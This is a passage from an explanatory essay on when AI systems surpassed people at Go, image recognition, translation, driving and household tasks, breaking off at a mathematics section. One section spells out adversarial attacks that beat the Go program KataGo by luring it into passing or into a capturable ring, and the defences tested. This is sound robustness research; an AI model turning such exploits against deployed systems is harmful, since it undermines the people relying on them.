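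AlphaGo Zero followed in October 2017 and learned without any human games. Later programs copied its training loop. In this loop, the program plays against itself, using search to choose each move, and the network then learns to predict both the chosen move and the eventual winner. Search finds better moves than the network does alone, so imitating the search improves the network, and a better network makes the next search stronger.

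AlphaGo Zero won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten Ke Jie. Grace uses this result to date the end of Go programs' passage through the range of human skill to 2017. Under the Elo rating system, if the earlier version could have won more than 11% of its games against Ke Jie, AlphaGo Zero would have won more than half against him.

### Was AlphaGo a jump?

The ratings in the table come from DeepMind's own tournament, except for the last, which is based on an estimate Brundage made of Lee's level in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016).

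| Date | Program | Rank or result | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 1987 | Best programs | Better than a beginner | – |
| 2009 | Several programs | Low amateur dan | – |
| 2011 | Zen | 5 dan | – |
| 2015 | Crazy Stone | 6 dan | 1929 |
| October 2015 | AlphaGo, one machine | – | 2890 |
| October 2015 | AlphaGo, many machines | Beat Fan Hui 5–0 | 3140 |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 | About 3500 or more |

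The AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was rated 1,211 points above Crazy Stone, the best of the older programs in the tournament. One amateur dan is about 230 rating points, so AlphaGo's lead was 5.3 dan. The program Zen had been gaining about one dan a year, so the lead equals 5.3 years of earlier progress. That is too little to count as even a moderate discontinuity, which requires ten years of progress.

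Another estimate of the trend is slower. Zen had reached 5 dan in 2011, and four years later the best older programs in the tournament were only at 6 dan. At that rate, a quarter of a dan a year, AlphaGo's lead equals 21 years of progress and counts as a moderate discontinuity. The faster trend deserves more weight because it comes from several years of regular ratings, while the slower one depends on two ranks rounded to whole numbers. Other programs were also improving faster again as they adopted neural networks. Brundage reports that one from Facebook had gained two or three dan in a few months, and that an experimental version of Zen briefly reached 7 dan in January 2016.

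AlphaGo also had far more computing power than its rivals. Crazy Stone ran on 32 ordinary processors. The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui used 1,202 of them, plus 176 graphics processors (GPUs), which run neural networks quickly. The next table shows how AlphaGo's lead over Crazy Stone shrinks on smaller hardware.

| AlphaGo version | Lead in Elo points | Years at one dan a year | Years at a quarter of a dan a year |
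|---|---|---|---|
| Many machines, 176 GPUs | 1,211 | 5.3 | 21 |
| One machine, 8 GPUs | 961 | 4.2 | 17 |
| One machine, 2 GPUs | 809 | 3.5 | 14 |
| One machine, 1 GPU | 252 | 1.1 | 4 |

Brundage suggests that hardware explains much of the jump, since AlphaGo with one GPU was only slightly stronger than the best older programs. But a second GPU added 557 points to its rating, while going from two to eight added only 152. One GPU was probably less than AlphaGo's networks needed, so that version is a poor guide to how good the method was. With two GPUs, AlphaGo was still three and a half dan stronger than the best older programs.

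Money and staff mattered as well. DeepMind had 15 to 20 people on AlphaGo, while Facebook's program came from one or two. Small projects had set the earlier trend, so a large company could expect to beat it simply by putting in more effort. The surprise was also less widespread than people later remembered. Crazy Stone's designer, Rémi Coulom, had thought success was about ten years away, but in 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita had extended the trend in ratings and predicted superhuman Go in four years, which was off by only one year.

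Yudkowsky draws the opposite lesson in a passage quoted on the wiki page *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*. He argues that AlphaGo added very little to earlier AI technology, yet broke the trend in playing strength. On this view, ideas can accumulate gradually while performance jumps when someone combines them. The published ratings support his claim that there was a jump. Adjusting for hardware and staff helps to explain it, but it would still have surprised anyone who relied on those ratings.

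Go programs did not need such large resources for long. In 2019 David Wu released KataGo, which learns by playing against itself, using an improved version of the AlphaGo Zero method. Wu (2019) reports in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* that after 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs, KataGo surpassed ELF OpenGo, which had trained on thousands of GPUs for two weeks. ELF OpenGo had won all 20 of its games against top professionals.

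### Thirty years or six months

Grace counts more than thirty years for Go programs to progress from beginner to champion. Slate Star Codex wrote that they went from never having beaten a professional to beating a world champion in six months. Both are true, because the six months cover only the top of the human range, from professional to world champion.

GnuGo, which played at 5 kyu, well above a beginner, had a rating of 431 in DeepMind's tournament. Fan Hui had a rating of 2908, and Lee about 3500. The gap between the two professionals is less than a fifth of the gap between GnuGo and Lee, and AlphaGo crossed only that smaller gap in the six months between its matches against them. Earlier programs had also been beating professionals with smaller and smaller handicaps, which is progress that the phrase "never beat a professional" leaves out.

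The thirty-year figure, by contrast, makes progress look more even than it was. The best published rating rose from Crazy Stone's 1929 to about 3500 in roughly a year, which is half the distance from GnuGo to Lee. Progress was therefore slow until the end, when only about a year separated programs that professionals could beat comfortably from one that defeated Lee.

### Beating KataGo with bad Go

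By 2022 KataGo was far stronger than any professional in normal play. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program that beat KataGo almost every time but lost to human amateurs. The program played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo, learning only how to beat that one opponent.

A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass while behind on points. This worked only when KataGo used little or no search. The team blocked the trick by forbidding KataGo to pass too early, then trained a new adversary, which found a more serious weakness. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture, though a human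 player would see it coming.

This adversary won 97% of its games against KataGo when KataGo ran 4,096 search steps per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best human. Even when KataGo ran ten million steps per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, it lost 36 of 50 games, or 72%. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who co-wrote the paper, studied the adversary's games and then played without computer help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on KGS. He even won after giving it a nine-stone handicap, a head start with which a human professional would almost never lose. Players have since used the ring attack against several other leading programs.

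KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. KataGo soon learned to defeat the original adversary, but after further training the adversary won 47% of its games against the new version at 4,096 steps. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three kinds of defence:

- **More training on ring positions.** A new adversary beat KataGo's network of May 2024 in 56% of games, even when KataGo used 65,536 steps per move. Another found an unrelated trick in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason.
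- **Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** After nine rounds, KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries, but the last one still won 42% of games at 65,536 steps. A newly trained adversary won 81% at 512 steps, though only 4% at 4,096.
- **A different kind of neural network.** The team built a Go program on a vision transformer, a design that processes the whole board at once, in case KataGo's network was too focused on local patterns. It lost 78% of its games to a ring attack.

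The defences made attacks harder to carry out but did not stop them. Tseng and colleagues suspect this is partly because a program trained by self-play never meets an opponent that plays differently. They suggest training against a much wider variety of attacks, or letting the program keep learning as its opponents adapt. In December 2025, *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* still listed the KataGo attacks among the known imperfections of superhuman Go programs.

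### Has a machine surpassed people at Go?

In ordinary play, the best programs are clearly better than the best person. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, played three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points. He said that "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game" (Son, *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*). In the first game, KataGo's second move, which Shin thought was a slight mistake, made his month of preparation useless, and he lost.

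Shin then won the other two games. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that many experts would have counted even one win as a success, and that some analysts had suggested he might need six stones. Shin was not confident that he could beat KataGo consistently with two stones. The professional player and commentator Park Jung-sang credited the result to ten years of training with AI. He thought even three stones would have been difficult without it.

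The ring attacks show that KataGo, although better than the best expert, was not better than every person. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary. These results violate an assumption of the Elo reasoning behind the 2017 date, that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A will usually beat C. Ratings still predict results well among people and programs that play normal Go, so 2017 remains a reasonable date for surpassing the best expert. There is no similar date for surpassing every person, because Pelrine could beat a superhuman program years later, and Shin's match did not test whether someone using the ring attack could still beat KataGo in 2026.

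## Image recognition and translation: disputed claims of human parity

A chess program and a chess player can settle which is better by playing each other. Image recognition and translation have no head-to-head contest, so researchers give people and machines the same test and compare the scores. The date when machines overtake people therefore depends on who takes the test and how the researchers mark it.

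### The ImageNet contest

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million photographs that people sorted by hand into over 20,000 categories. From 2010, a yearly contest used 1,000 of the categories and about 1.2 million of the images. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) explains that the contest drove progress because everyone trained on the same images and faced the same hidden test.

Each test image has one official label, such as "cowboy boot". A program makes five guesses and is right if any of them matches the label. The top-5 error is the share of images on which all five guesses are wrong. The test allows five guesses because a photograph of a desk may also show a laptop, a mouse and a mug, and nobody can tell from the picture which of them the label refers to.

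The first winners relied on features that programmers had designed by hand, and the best entry of 2010 had an error rate of 28.2%. In 2012 a convolutional neural network called AlexNet reached 16.4%. Such a network slides small filters across the image in many layers. Early layers respond to edges and patches of colour, and later ones to combinations such as fur or a wheel. The network learns its filters from labelled images, so programmers don't have to design them. By 2014 all the top contestants used such networks, and the winner, Google's GoogLeNet, had an error rate of 6.7%.

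AlexNet was a smaller jump than its fame suggests. The winning error had fallen by about 2 percentage points between the first two annual contests, and AlexNet cut it by nearly 10 more, which put it three or four years ahead of the trend. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* likewise found no discontinuity of more than ten years, although two contests are a very thin basis for a trend.

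### Where the 5.1% came from

The contest's organisers measured human performance themselves. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) report in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* that untrained people found the task extremely hard, mostly because they didn't know which categories existed. So the organisers used two annotators who practised first. Both chose up to five labels per image from a list of all 1,000 categories, which showed 13 example pictures for each category.

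The first annotator practised on 500 images, labelled 1,500 and had an error rate of 5.1%. The second practised on only 100, labelled 258 and had an error rate of 12.0%. Later reports called 5.1% "human level", though it describes one person who made about 77 mistakes. With a sample of that size, the same person could easily have had an error rate anywhere from 4% to 6.2% on a different 1,500 images.

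People and machines also made different kinds of mistakes. More than a third of the first annotator's mistakes came from confusing similar animals, since the categories include 118 breeds of dog. Another quarter came from overlooking the correct category. GoogLeNet rarely confused similar animals, but about a fifth of its errors involved small or thin objects, such as an ant on a stem, which caused none of the annotator's errors.

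In February 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reported an error of 4.94%, the first published result below the human figure of 5.1%. The difference is two or three images in 1,500, far less than the uncertainty in the human figure. The result also required combining six networks, since the best single network had an error of 5.71%. The team cautioned that the result did not show machine vision to be better than human vision in general, because machines still made obvious mistakes with everyday objects. Later that year, a network called ResNet won the contest with an error of 3.57%, too far below the human figure to be explained by the choice of images.

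### How long the crossing took

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) measures how long AI took to go from beginner level to beating the trained annotator. Its beginner score comes from five people, some of them friends of the researchers, who got between 74% and 89% of the images right, with a median of 81%. AlexNet passed that median in 2012, and Microsoft's networks passed the trained annotator three years later, in 2015.

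Other human baselines from the same sources give different dates for parity. The last row of the table counts an image as correct if either of the two trained annotators got it right, which overstates human accuracy because it allows up to ten guesses per image.

| Human baseline | Top-5 error | First system to match it | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest of five untrained people | 26% | Contest winner | 2011 |
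| Median untrained person | 19% | AlexNet | 2012 |
| Second trained annotator | 12.0% | Clarifai | 2013 |
| Best untrained person | 11% | GoogLeNet | 2014 |
| First trained annotator | 5.1% | Microsoft's six networks | 2015 |
| Either trained annotator | 2.4% | SENet | 2017 |

The crossing took six years if measured from the weakest person to the pair of annotators, but only one year if measured from the best untrained person to the first annotator. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* dates it from 2013 to 2017 using another rule, in which a beginner makes about twice as many errors as the trained annotator and a superhuman program makes half as many. All of these periods are far shorter than the four decades that chess took, so the crossing on this test was comparatively fast whichever baseline is used. However, a better test of people raises doubts about whether the crossing was over by 2015.

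### Testing people and models again

*Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) argues that the two usual ways of scoring programs are flawed. Allowing five guesses is too generous, because ImageNet has only five kinds of turtle and a program shown a turtle can name them all. Allowing one guess is too strict when a photograph shows several objects. One wedding photograph is officially labelled "picket fence", so a program that answers "gown" is marked wrong, although the gown is in the foreground and the fence is behind it.

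The team allowed one guess per image but accepted any correct answer. Three of its members reviewed 182,597 answers that 72 models had given for about 40,000 images, and decided which were right. About 18% of the original ImageNet images they reviewed had more than one correct label.

Five members of the team then trained for two months. They drilled on dogs, insects and monkeys, and wrote a guide to telling similar categories apart. Each labelled 2,000 images, half from ImageNet and half from ImageNetV2, a later set that some of the team had collected in nearly the same way as the original.

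| Correct answers | Original images | New images | Original, objects only | New, objects only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model | 95.5% | 89.6% | 95.0% | 89.1% |
| Five people | 91.9–97.3% | 91.1–96.7% | 97.0–99.1% | 96.7–99.8% |

The best model beat two of the five people on the original images and lost to the other three, but on the new images it lost to all five. The people did about equally well on both sets, while every model did worse on the new one, which suggests that the models had learned peculiarities of the original collection as well as how to recognise things. When the team left out animals and counted only objects, even the weakest person beat the best model.

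These five people were not typical, and three of them had seen the test images while reviewing the labels. Those three waited six months before training, to forget the images. The two who had never seen the images also beat the best model on both sets, so memory can't explain the result. All five scored 3 to 9 points higher than the models of early 2015, when the first claims of superhuman accuracy appeared. Those models had matched a person who had practiced on 500 images, which takes about a day at the annotators' pace of one image a minute. In 2020, the best models roughly matched people with two months of training, but only on familiar images.

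Models have improved since then, but errors in the labels make it hard to say by how much. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled 50,000 ImageNet images and judged about 12% of the original labels to be wrong. The strongest model they tested, EVA-02, gets 91.4% right by the new labels. By their figures, it also gives the original, wrong label for roughly a third or more of the images on which the old and new labels conflict. A person who looked only at the picture would seldom make the same mistake as the label, so a model that already scores highly can score higher by learning the labellers' habits. Volkov and colleagues did not test people against the new labels, so their work does not provide a new date for when models surpassed people.

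### Reading clocks

AI models have struggled with some tasks that most people learn as children. ClockBench, a test that Alek Safar launched in September 2025, measures how well models read 180 analogue clock faces. For each one, the model must decide whether the time shown is possible and, if so, report it. Further questions involve adding or subtracting time, turning a hand or changing the time zone.

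At the launch, the best of eleven models read 13.3% of the clocks correctly, while five people averaged 89.1%, according to Illingworth's *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (2026). By March 2026 the best model, GPT-5.4, had reached 50.1% against 90.1% for people, according to the highlights of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, though the report's chart shows 50.6% and 90.7%. In September, GPT-5.6 Sol Max led with 66.7%. The gap between people and the best model had shrunk from 76 points to 24 in a year.

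The models' mistakes on ClockBench are also larger, typically between one and three hours, compared with three minutes for humans. Mixing up the hour hand and the minute hand can produce errors of that size. According to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*, models that read a clock correctly almost always answered the further questions correctly too, so arithmetic is not the problem.

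Stanford HAI describes an experiment in which extra training on 5,000 artificial pictures of clocks helped models read familiar styles, but the models still failed on photographs of real clocks and on distorted dials or thinner hands. A test full of unusual clocks may therefore understate how well a model reads an ordinary kitchen clock. *It's Always 10:10* (Cazzaniga, 2026), a study of computer-generated pictures of clocks, used AI models to read the dials and reports agreement of 96% to 97%. Two readers can make the same mistake, so agreement doesn't prove that the readings were accurate, but it would be surprising if the models were mostly guessing.

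Progress has also been uneven on other visual tasks. Understanding AI's *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding* found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 consistently solved many picture problems that the best models of 2025 could not, yet reasoned about shapes no better than young children. A newer test, Humanity's Sixth Sense, covers things people judge at a glance, such as whether a car will fit through a gap or who in a room holds the unspoken authority. People got 93.1% right and the best model, GPT-6 Astra, got 53.6%, according to the Russian news report *Бенчмарк Humanity's Sixth Sense показал* (2026). The testers attributed 94% of the models' errors to missed visual details and 5% to faulty logic.

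### Parity in translation

In March 2018 Microsoft announced that its system had matched professional translators. Hassan and colleagues reported the result in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*. They took about 2,000 sentences from the news test of WMT, a yearly translation contest, and had bilingual crowd workers score human and machine translations of each sentence from 0 to 100. The team defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the average scores. By that definition, the system matched professional translators, and it outperformed amateurs.

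This definition makes parity easier to reach when the judges are less careful. Suppose professional translations deserve 3 points more than the machine's. Expert judges who agree closely with one another would detect the difference, but hurried judges whose scores vary widely might not, and the machine would then have reached parity only by the hurried judges' scores.

Läubli, Sennrich and Volk replied later that year in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* They used Microsoft's own translations but asked professional translators to choose between the human and the machine version. When judging accuracy, the translators had no significant preference on single sentences but preferred the human version of whole documents. They found the human version more fluent in both cases.

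Some translation errors can't be seen in a single sentence. If a program translates a company's name in two different ways, each sentence may read well, but someone reading the whole article will think it is about two companies. Chinese also often leaves out the subject of a sentence, so a translator may have to look back several lines to choose between "he" and "she". Microsoft's system translated one sentence at a time, so it could not use earlier sentences.

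The choice of test sentences also affected the result. About half of the Chinese text was itself translated from English, and translated text tends to be simpler and closer to English in structure. Toral and colleagues showed in *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) that the evidence for parity disappeared when they kept only the sentences originally written in Chinese, which is the kind of text people need translated when they want to read a Chinese newspaper in English.

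How judges count errors can also reverse a ranking. Freitag and colleagues, in *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), had professional translators mark every error in translations from the 2020 WMT contest, with the surrounding text in view. A translation usually lost 1 point for a minor error and 5 for a major one, so a single reversed meaning would count for more than four clumsy phrases. The professionals clearly preferred the human translations to the machine ones, and crowd workers had ranked the same translations quite differently.

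The WMT organisers have since adopted much of this criticism. In their 2024 report, subtitled *The LLM Era Is Here but MT Is Not Solved Yet*, they described general language models (LLMs) as leading translators but said machine translation (MT) still needed improvement. For the 2025 contest they picked difficult texts, supplied them as whole documents and had professional annotators mark the errors. They subtitled that year's report *Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets*. The 2018 result therefore holds for separate news sentences judged by crowd workers, but 2018 is a poor date for when machines matched professional translators in general.

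### Choosing a human baseline

The right human baseline depends on what someone wants to know. An app that names garden birds does what its user would otherwise do, so the fair comparison is with an untrained person. A program meant to replace a museum's beetle specialist should be tested against that specialist. On ImageNet, neither of the trained annotators was an expert on animals, and Russakovsky and colleagues expected experts to make far fewer errors of the kind the first annotator made most often.

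The mix of easy and difficult images in a test can change the date when machines overtake people, even if the people stay the same. ImageNet has 118 categories of dog and 590 of objects. The best models would have overtaken the five people in Shankar's team sooner if the test had included more dogs, and later if it had included more household objects. Those five also beat the best model on images that typically took them a minute or less, about three quarters of the test. AIhub's *Image recognition accuracy* (2024) points out that nobody has had a good measure of how difficult an image is, which makes it hard to judge how close machines are to human level.

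A single summary score can make the same result look large or small. The AI Index divides the best model's score by the human baseline, so 105% means the model scored 5% higher than people. If the human error is 5.1%, SENet's error of 2.25% gives a score of 103%, which looks like a narrow win even though SENet makes fewer than half as many mistakes. Shankar and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for dogs, other animals and objects. In 2020, this would have shown that the best model was ahead of some trained people on animals but behind all of them on objects.

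## Driving and household work: physical tasks

A self-driving car or household robot has to deal with situations that aren't fixed in advance, unlike the pictures in an image test, and its mistakes can hurt people. This work is an example of Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find easy can be hard to automate.

### From the desert to city streets

In March 2004 DARPA, the US military's research agency, offered $1 million to the team whose driverless vehicle was fastest over a course of about 142 miles in the Mojave Desert. Fifteen vehicles started and none finished. The one that went farthest got stuck after a little more than seven miles. In 2005 five vehicles completed a 132-mile desert course, and in 2007 six finished a race through mock city streets with other traffic.

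This rapid progress encouraged bold forecasts. Google began its self-driving car project in 2009, and in 2012 its co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be able to use such cars within five years. In 2019 Elon Musk, the head of the carmaker Tesla, predicted that more than a million robotaxis (driverless taxis) would be on the road by the following year. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, three years later than Brin had predicted. By late 2025 it had about 2,500 robotaxis, according to Stanford HAI.

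The races had shown that a car could follow a road and avoid obstacles, which is most of driving. A car that carries passengers without a driver must also handle events that occur once in many thousands of miles, so developers have to drive long distances to encounter them. Google's test cars covered only about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015.

Two accidents also set the industry back. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. In 2023 a robotaxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. Both companies eventually gave up their robotaxi programmes.

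Waymo's driverless mileage in Phoenix rose from 74,000 miles in 2020 to 20.9 million in 2024, and by November 2026 the company was providing more than half a million rides a week across its cities. In China, Baidu's Apollo Go provided about 11 million driverless rides in 2025. These cars need no human supervision, but they work only in certain areas and conditions, and no car can yet drive itself everywhere a person can. Remote staff can also advise the cars in ambiguous situations.

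### Comparing Waymo with human drivers

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they were in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance (0.67 per million miles, compared with 3.77), regardless of who was at fault. It calculates a 95% reduction in crashes that killed or seriously injured someone.

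Waymo calculated the human crash rate from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. It counted only passenger vehicles and excluded freeways. It gave more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most, because crashes are more common in dense parts of a city. It also raised the rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that people never report. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74%. Waymo made no such adjustment for crashes in which an airbag went off, and its cars still had 82% fewer of those.

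Waymo has an interest in these results, but outside researchers have reached similar ones by a different method. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, studied crashes from 2021 to 2024 for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. Until the rules changed in June 2025, companies had to report even bumps that a person would ignore. So the researchers read each crash report and counted only the crashes they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, which is 68% fewer per mile than human drivers had. They had 81% fewer injury crashes.

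The IIHS study still relies on Waymo's mileage figures and on judgments of the crash reports that it describes as subjective. About half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, which left fewer people to injure. Having fewer people at risk is a benefit of driverless cars, but it doesn't show that they drive better.

Estimates of how often human drivers crash can differ greatly even within one city. Teoh and colleagues put the human rate of injury crashes around San Francisco at 1.27 per million miles, while Waymo put it at 6.71. Allowing for unreported crashes would raise the lower figure only to about 1.9. Much of the remaining gap is probably due to geography, since Teoh and colleagues' figure covers a wide area that includes Oakland, while Waymo's gives more weight to the dense streets its cars use. Waymo's cars have a lower crash rate than either human estimate, but how much lower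 in San Francisco depends heavily on which estimate is used.

Reports of individual crashes also suggest that Waymo's cars drive well in ordinary traffic. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. When the Waymo made a mistake, it was nearly always too cautious, for example by stopping in a bad place.

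### Safer on average, worse in rare situations

Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025. Its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, called freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master", as Baron reported in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*. On 18 May 2026, seven of its cars drove between traffic cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo stopped its freeway rides and recalled all 3,871 of its vehicles to correct the software. According to the recall filing, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), the cars were "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards" or failing to recognise the construction zone.

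Freeway rides resumed in July, but the problem came back. On 5 November three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101. The next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November California banned the company's driverless cars from its freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo suspended freeway rides in every city that had them. The company said the construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

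Waymo's cars have had trouble with other unusual situations too. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025, after cars passed school buses with their stop arms out, and paused operations in Georgia and Texas in May 2026, after cars entered flooded streets. A CNN analysis in June 2026 found hundreds of incidents in which robotaxis allegedly made dangerous manoeuvres or struggled with obstacles that people handle by instinct. Waymo replied that these incidents were largely isolated, according to Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

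A car can be much safer than people on average and still be much worse in rare situations. Suppose that one mile in every thousand involves something unusual, and that crashes per million miles are as follows:

| | Human driver | Driverless car |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary miles | 4 | 0.6 |
| Unusual miles | 10 | 100 |
| All miles together | 4.0 | 0.7 |

The driverless car is ten times as dangerous as a person in unusual situations, but it has 83% fewer crashes overall because those situations are so rare in its driving. If its routes changed so that one mile in twenty was unusual, its overall crash rate would rise to about 5.6, above the human rate of 4.3. A safety record from one set of roads therefore may not hold on another. Waymo's 82% figure excludes freeways, so it is consistent with California's ban but doesn't address the state's concerns.

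Rare situations are hard for a driverless car partly because it has few examples to learn from. A person who has never seen a particular road closure still knows what workers and cones mean. Waymo's cars also run the same software, so they can all make the same mistake. In May, seven of them misread a closure and ended up in the wrong lane.

Crash statistics can also miss the harm that odd behaviour causes. In October 2025 a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway, which it was not equipped for, and it stopped in the right-hand lane. An SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Waymo's comparison counts only crashes in which something touches the Waymo, so it would leave out a crash like this one even on a city street. Police records also leave out human drivers who contribute to a crash without being hit, but the omission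 favours whichever kind of driver more often stops unexpectedly.

### How many miles it takes to prove safety

Fatal crashes are so rare that even a long record without one proves little. If a fleet's true death rate is r per mile, the chance that it drives N miles without a death is

chance of no deaths = (1 − r)^N ≈ e^(−rN)

This chance is 5% when rN is about 3. If the true rate were higher than 3/N, a record of no deaths would be less than 5% likely, so such a record rules out higher rates with 95% confidence. In other words:

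highest plausible death rate after N miles without a death ≈ 3 ÷ N

American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A fleet of self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe. Kalra and Paddock calculated in the RAND report *Driving to Safety* (2016) that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

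A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. Showing that a fleet is safer than human drivers, rather than about as safe, can take far more miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet with a true death rate 20% below the human one would need about 11 billion miles to have a good chance of proving it. Injuries are far more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so a fleet could show that it matches human drivers by going 3.9 million miles without one. Researchers can therefore already compare injuries, but not deaths.

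Waymo's 271 million miles are close to the 275 million in the calculation, but the 275 million applies only to a fleet with no deaths. Waymo's cars have been in fatal crashes that others caused. In August 2026 a man in Dallas died after a car knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026). A fair comparison has to count such deaths for both human drivers and machines, or for neither. Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has too few miles to detect a difference.

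The required distance also depends on the human baseline. The rate of 1.09 counts deaths on all American roads. Teoh and colleagues counted vehicles involved in fatal crashes on city streets, and their figures give about 2.2 per 100 million miles. By that measure, a fleet would need about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show that it matched human drivers. Waymo had no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles they studied, but a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would average only about one over that distance, and would have none about a third of the time.

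Both sides of the comparison between Waymo and human drivers change over time. Waymo keeps changing its software, so miles driven by an older version are only indirect evidence about the current one. The death rate from human driving fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because cars became safer.

### When did cars surpass drivers?

The best vehicles in the 2007 race drove roughly as well as a learner, who can usually manage city streets with some supervision, so 2007 is a reasonable start for the period in which machines went from learner to average driver. By 2024, there was strong evidence that Waymo's cars had fewer injury crashes than the average driver, at least on city streets in a few places with little snow. That makes the period about 17 years, though the cars may have passed the average driver earlier, because they had to drive many miles before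 anyone could show it. Showing that they cause fewer deaths takes even longer.

The average driver is much worse than the best drivers. Human crash rates include crashes by people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo has compared its system with a model of a sober driver who is watching the road, but nobody can calculate the actual crash rate of such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. There is therefore no good date for when cars surpassed the best drivers. Waymo's cars have driven too few freeway miles for a comparison there with even the average driver, and the construction-zone failures suggest that the cars still can't do something most people can.

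### Robots in the home

Household robots are much further behind. The highlights of Stanford HAI's 2026 report contrast success on 12% of "real household tasks" with 89.4% in a software simulation. The report's full chapter shows that both figures come from simulations, so the difference between them doesn't measure a gap between simulated and real-world performance.

The higher figure comes from RLBench, which tests a simulated robot on 18 short tasks, such as picking up or stacking objects, after 100 demonstrations of each. The lower one comes from BEHAVIOR-1K. Its chores are also simulated, but they are "real" in the sense that its designers asked people which chores they wanted robots to do. They require a robot to move around a home and complete many steps. In the 2025 contest, the best team completed 12.4% of the chores and about 26% of the goals within them, so its robot often finished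 only part of a chore.

A long task is hard because each step is another chance to fail. A robot that succeeds at 89.4% of its steps and cannot recover from mistakes will finish a 19-step chore only about 12% of the time (0.894^19). To finish it 90% of the time, the robot would need to succeed at about 99.4% of its steps. The two tests use different tasks, so this calculation does not fully explain the gap between them, but it shows that a robot can be good at short actions and still rarely finish a long chore.

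Robots do better in workplaces where little changes from day to day. Figure AI's humanoid robot spent 11 months at a BMW factory in South Carolina, where it loaded more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours of work. A home is less predictable, since laundry lands in a different heap each time and someone may have left a chair in the way. Driving is also simpler than housework in one respect, because a car mostly has to avoid touching things, while a household robot must handle objects that bend, spill and break.

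Newer robots use a single neural network that turns camera images and spoken or written instructions directly into movements. The company Physical Intelligence has used this approach to make different kinds of robots fold laundry without retraining each one for the task. The main obstacle is a shortage of training data. Language models learn from billions of pages that people have already written, but to produce robot data, someone has to operate a robot or build a detailed simulation. Stanford HAI judged in early 2026 that the approach was still at the research stage.

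Even so, scores may rise quickly. The best RLBench score rose from about 48% in 2022 to 89.4% by January 2026, and success rates on longer chores could rise even faster once individual steps become reliable. In the 19-step example, raising the success rate of each step from 89.4% to 98% would increase the share of chores completed from 12% to 68%.

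## Mathematics: from arithmetic to open problems

Machines have gone much further in mathematics than in housework. One failed step can ruin a proof, just as it can ruin a household chore, but a computer can easily check a proof's steps, and a failed attempt does no damage. Machines overtook people at arithmetic in the 1940s and at solving famous open problems in 2026.

### Arithmetic, calculus and early proofs

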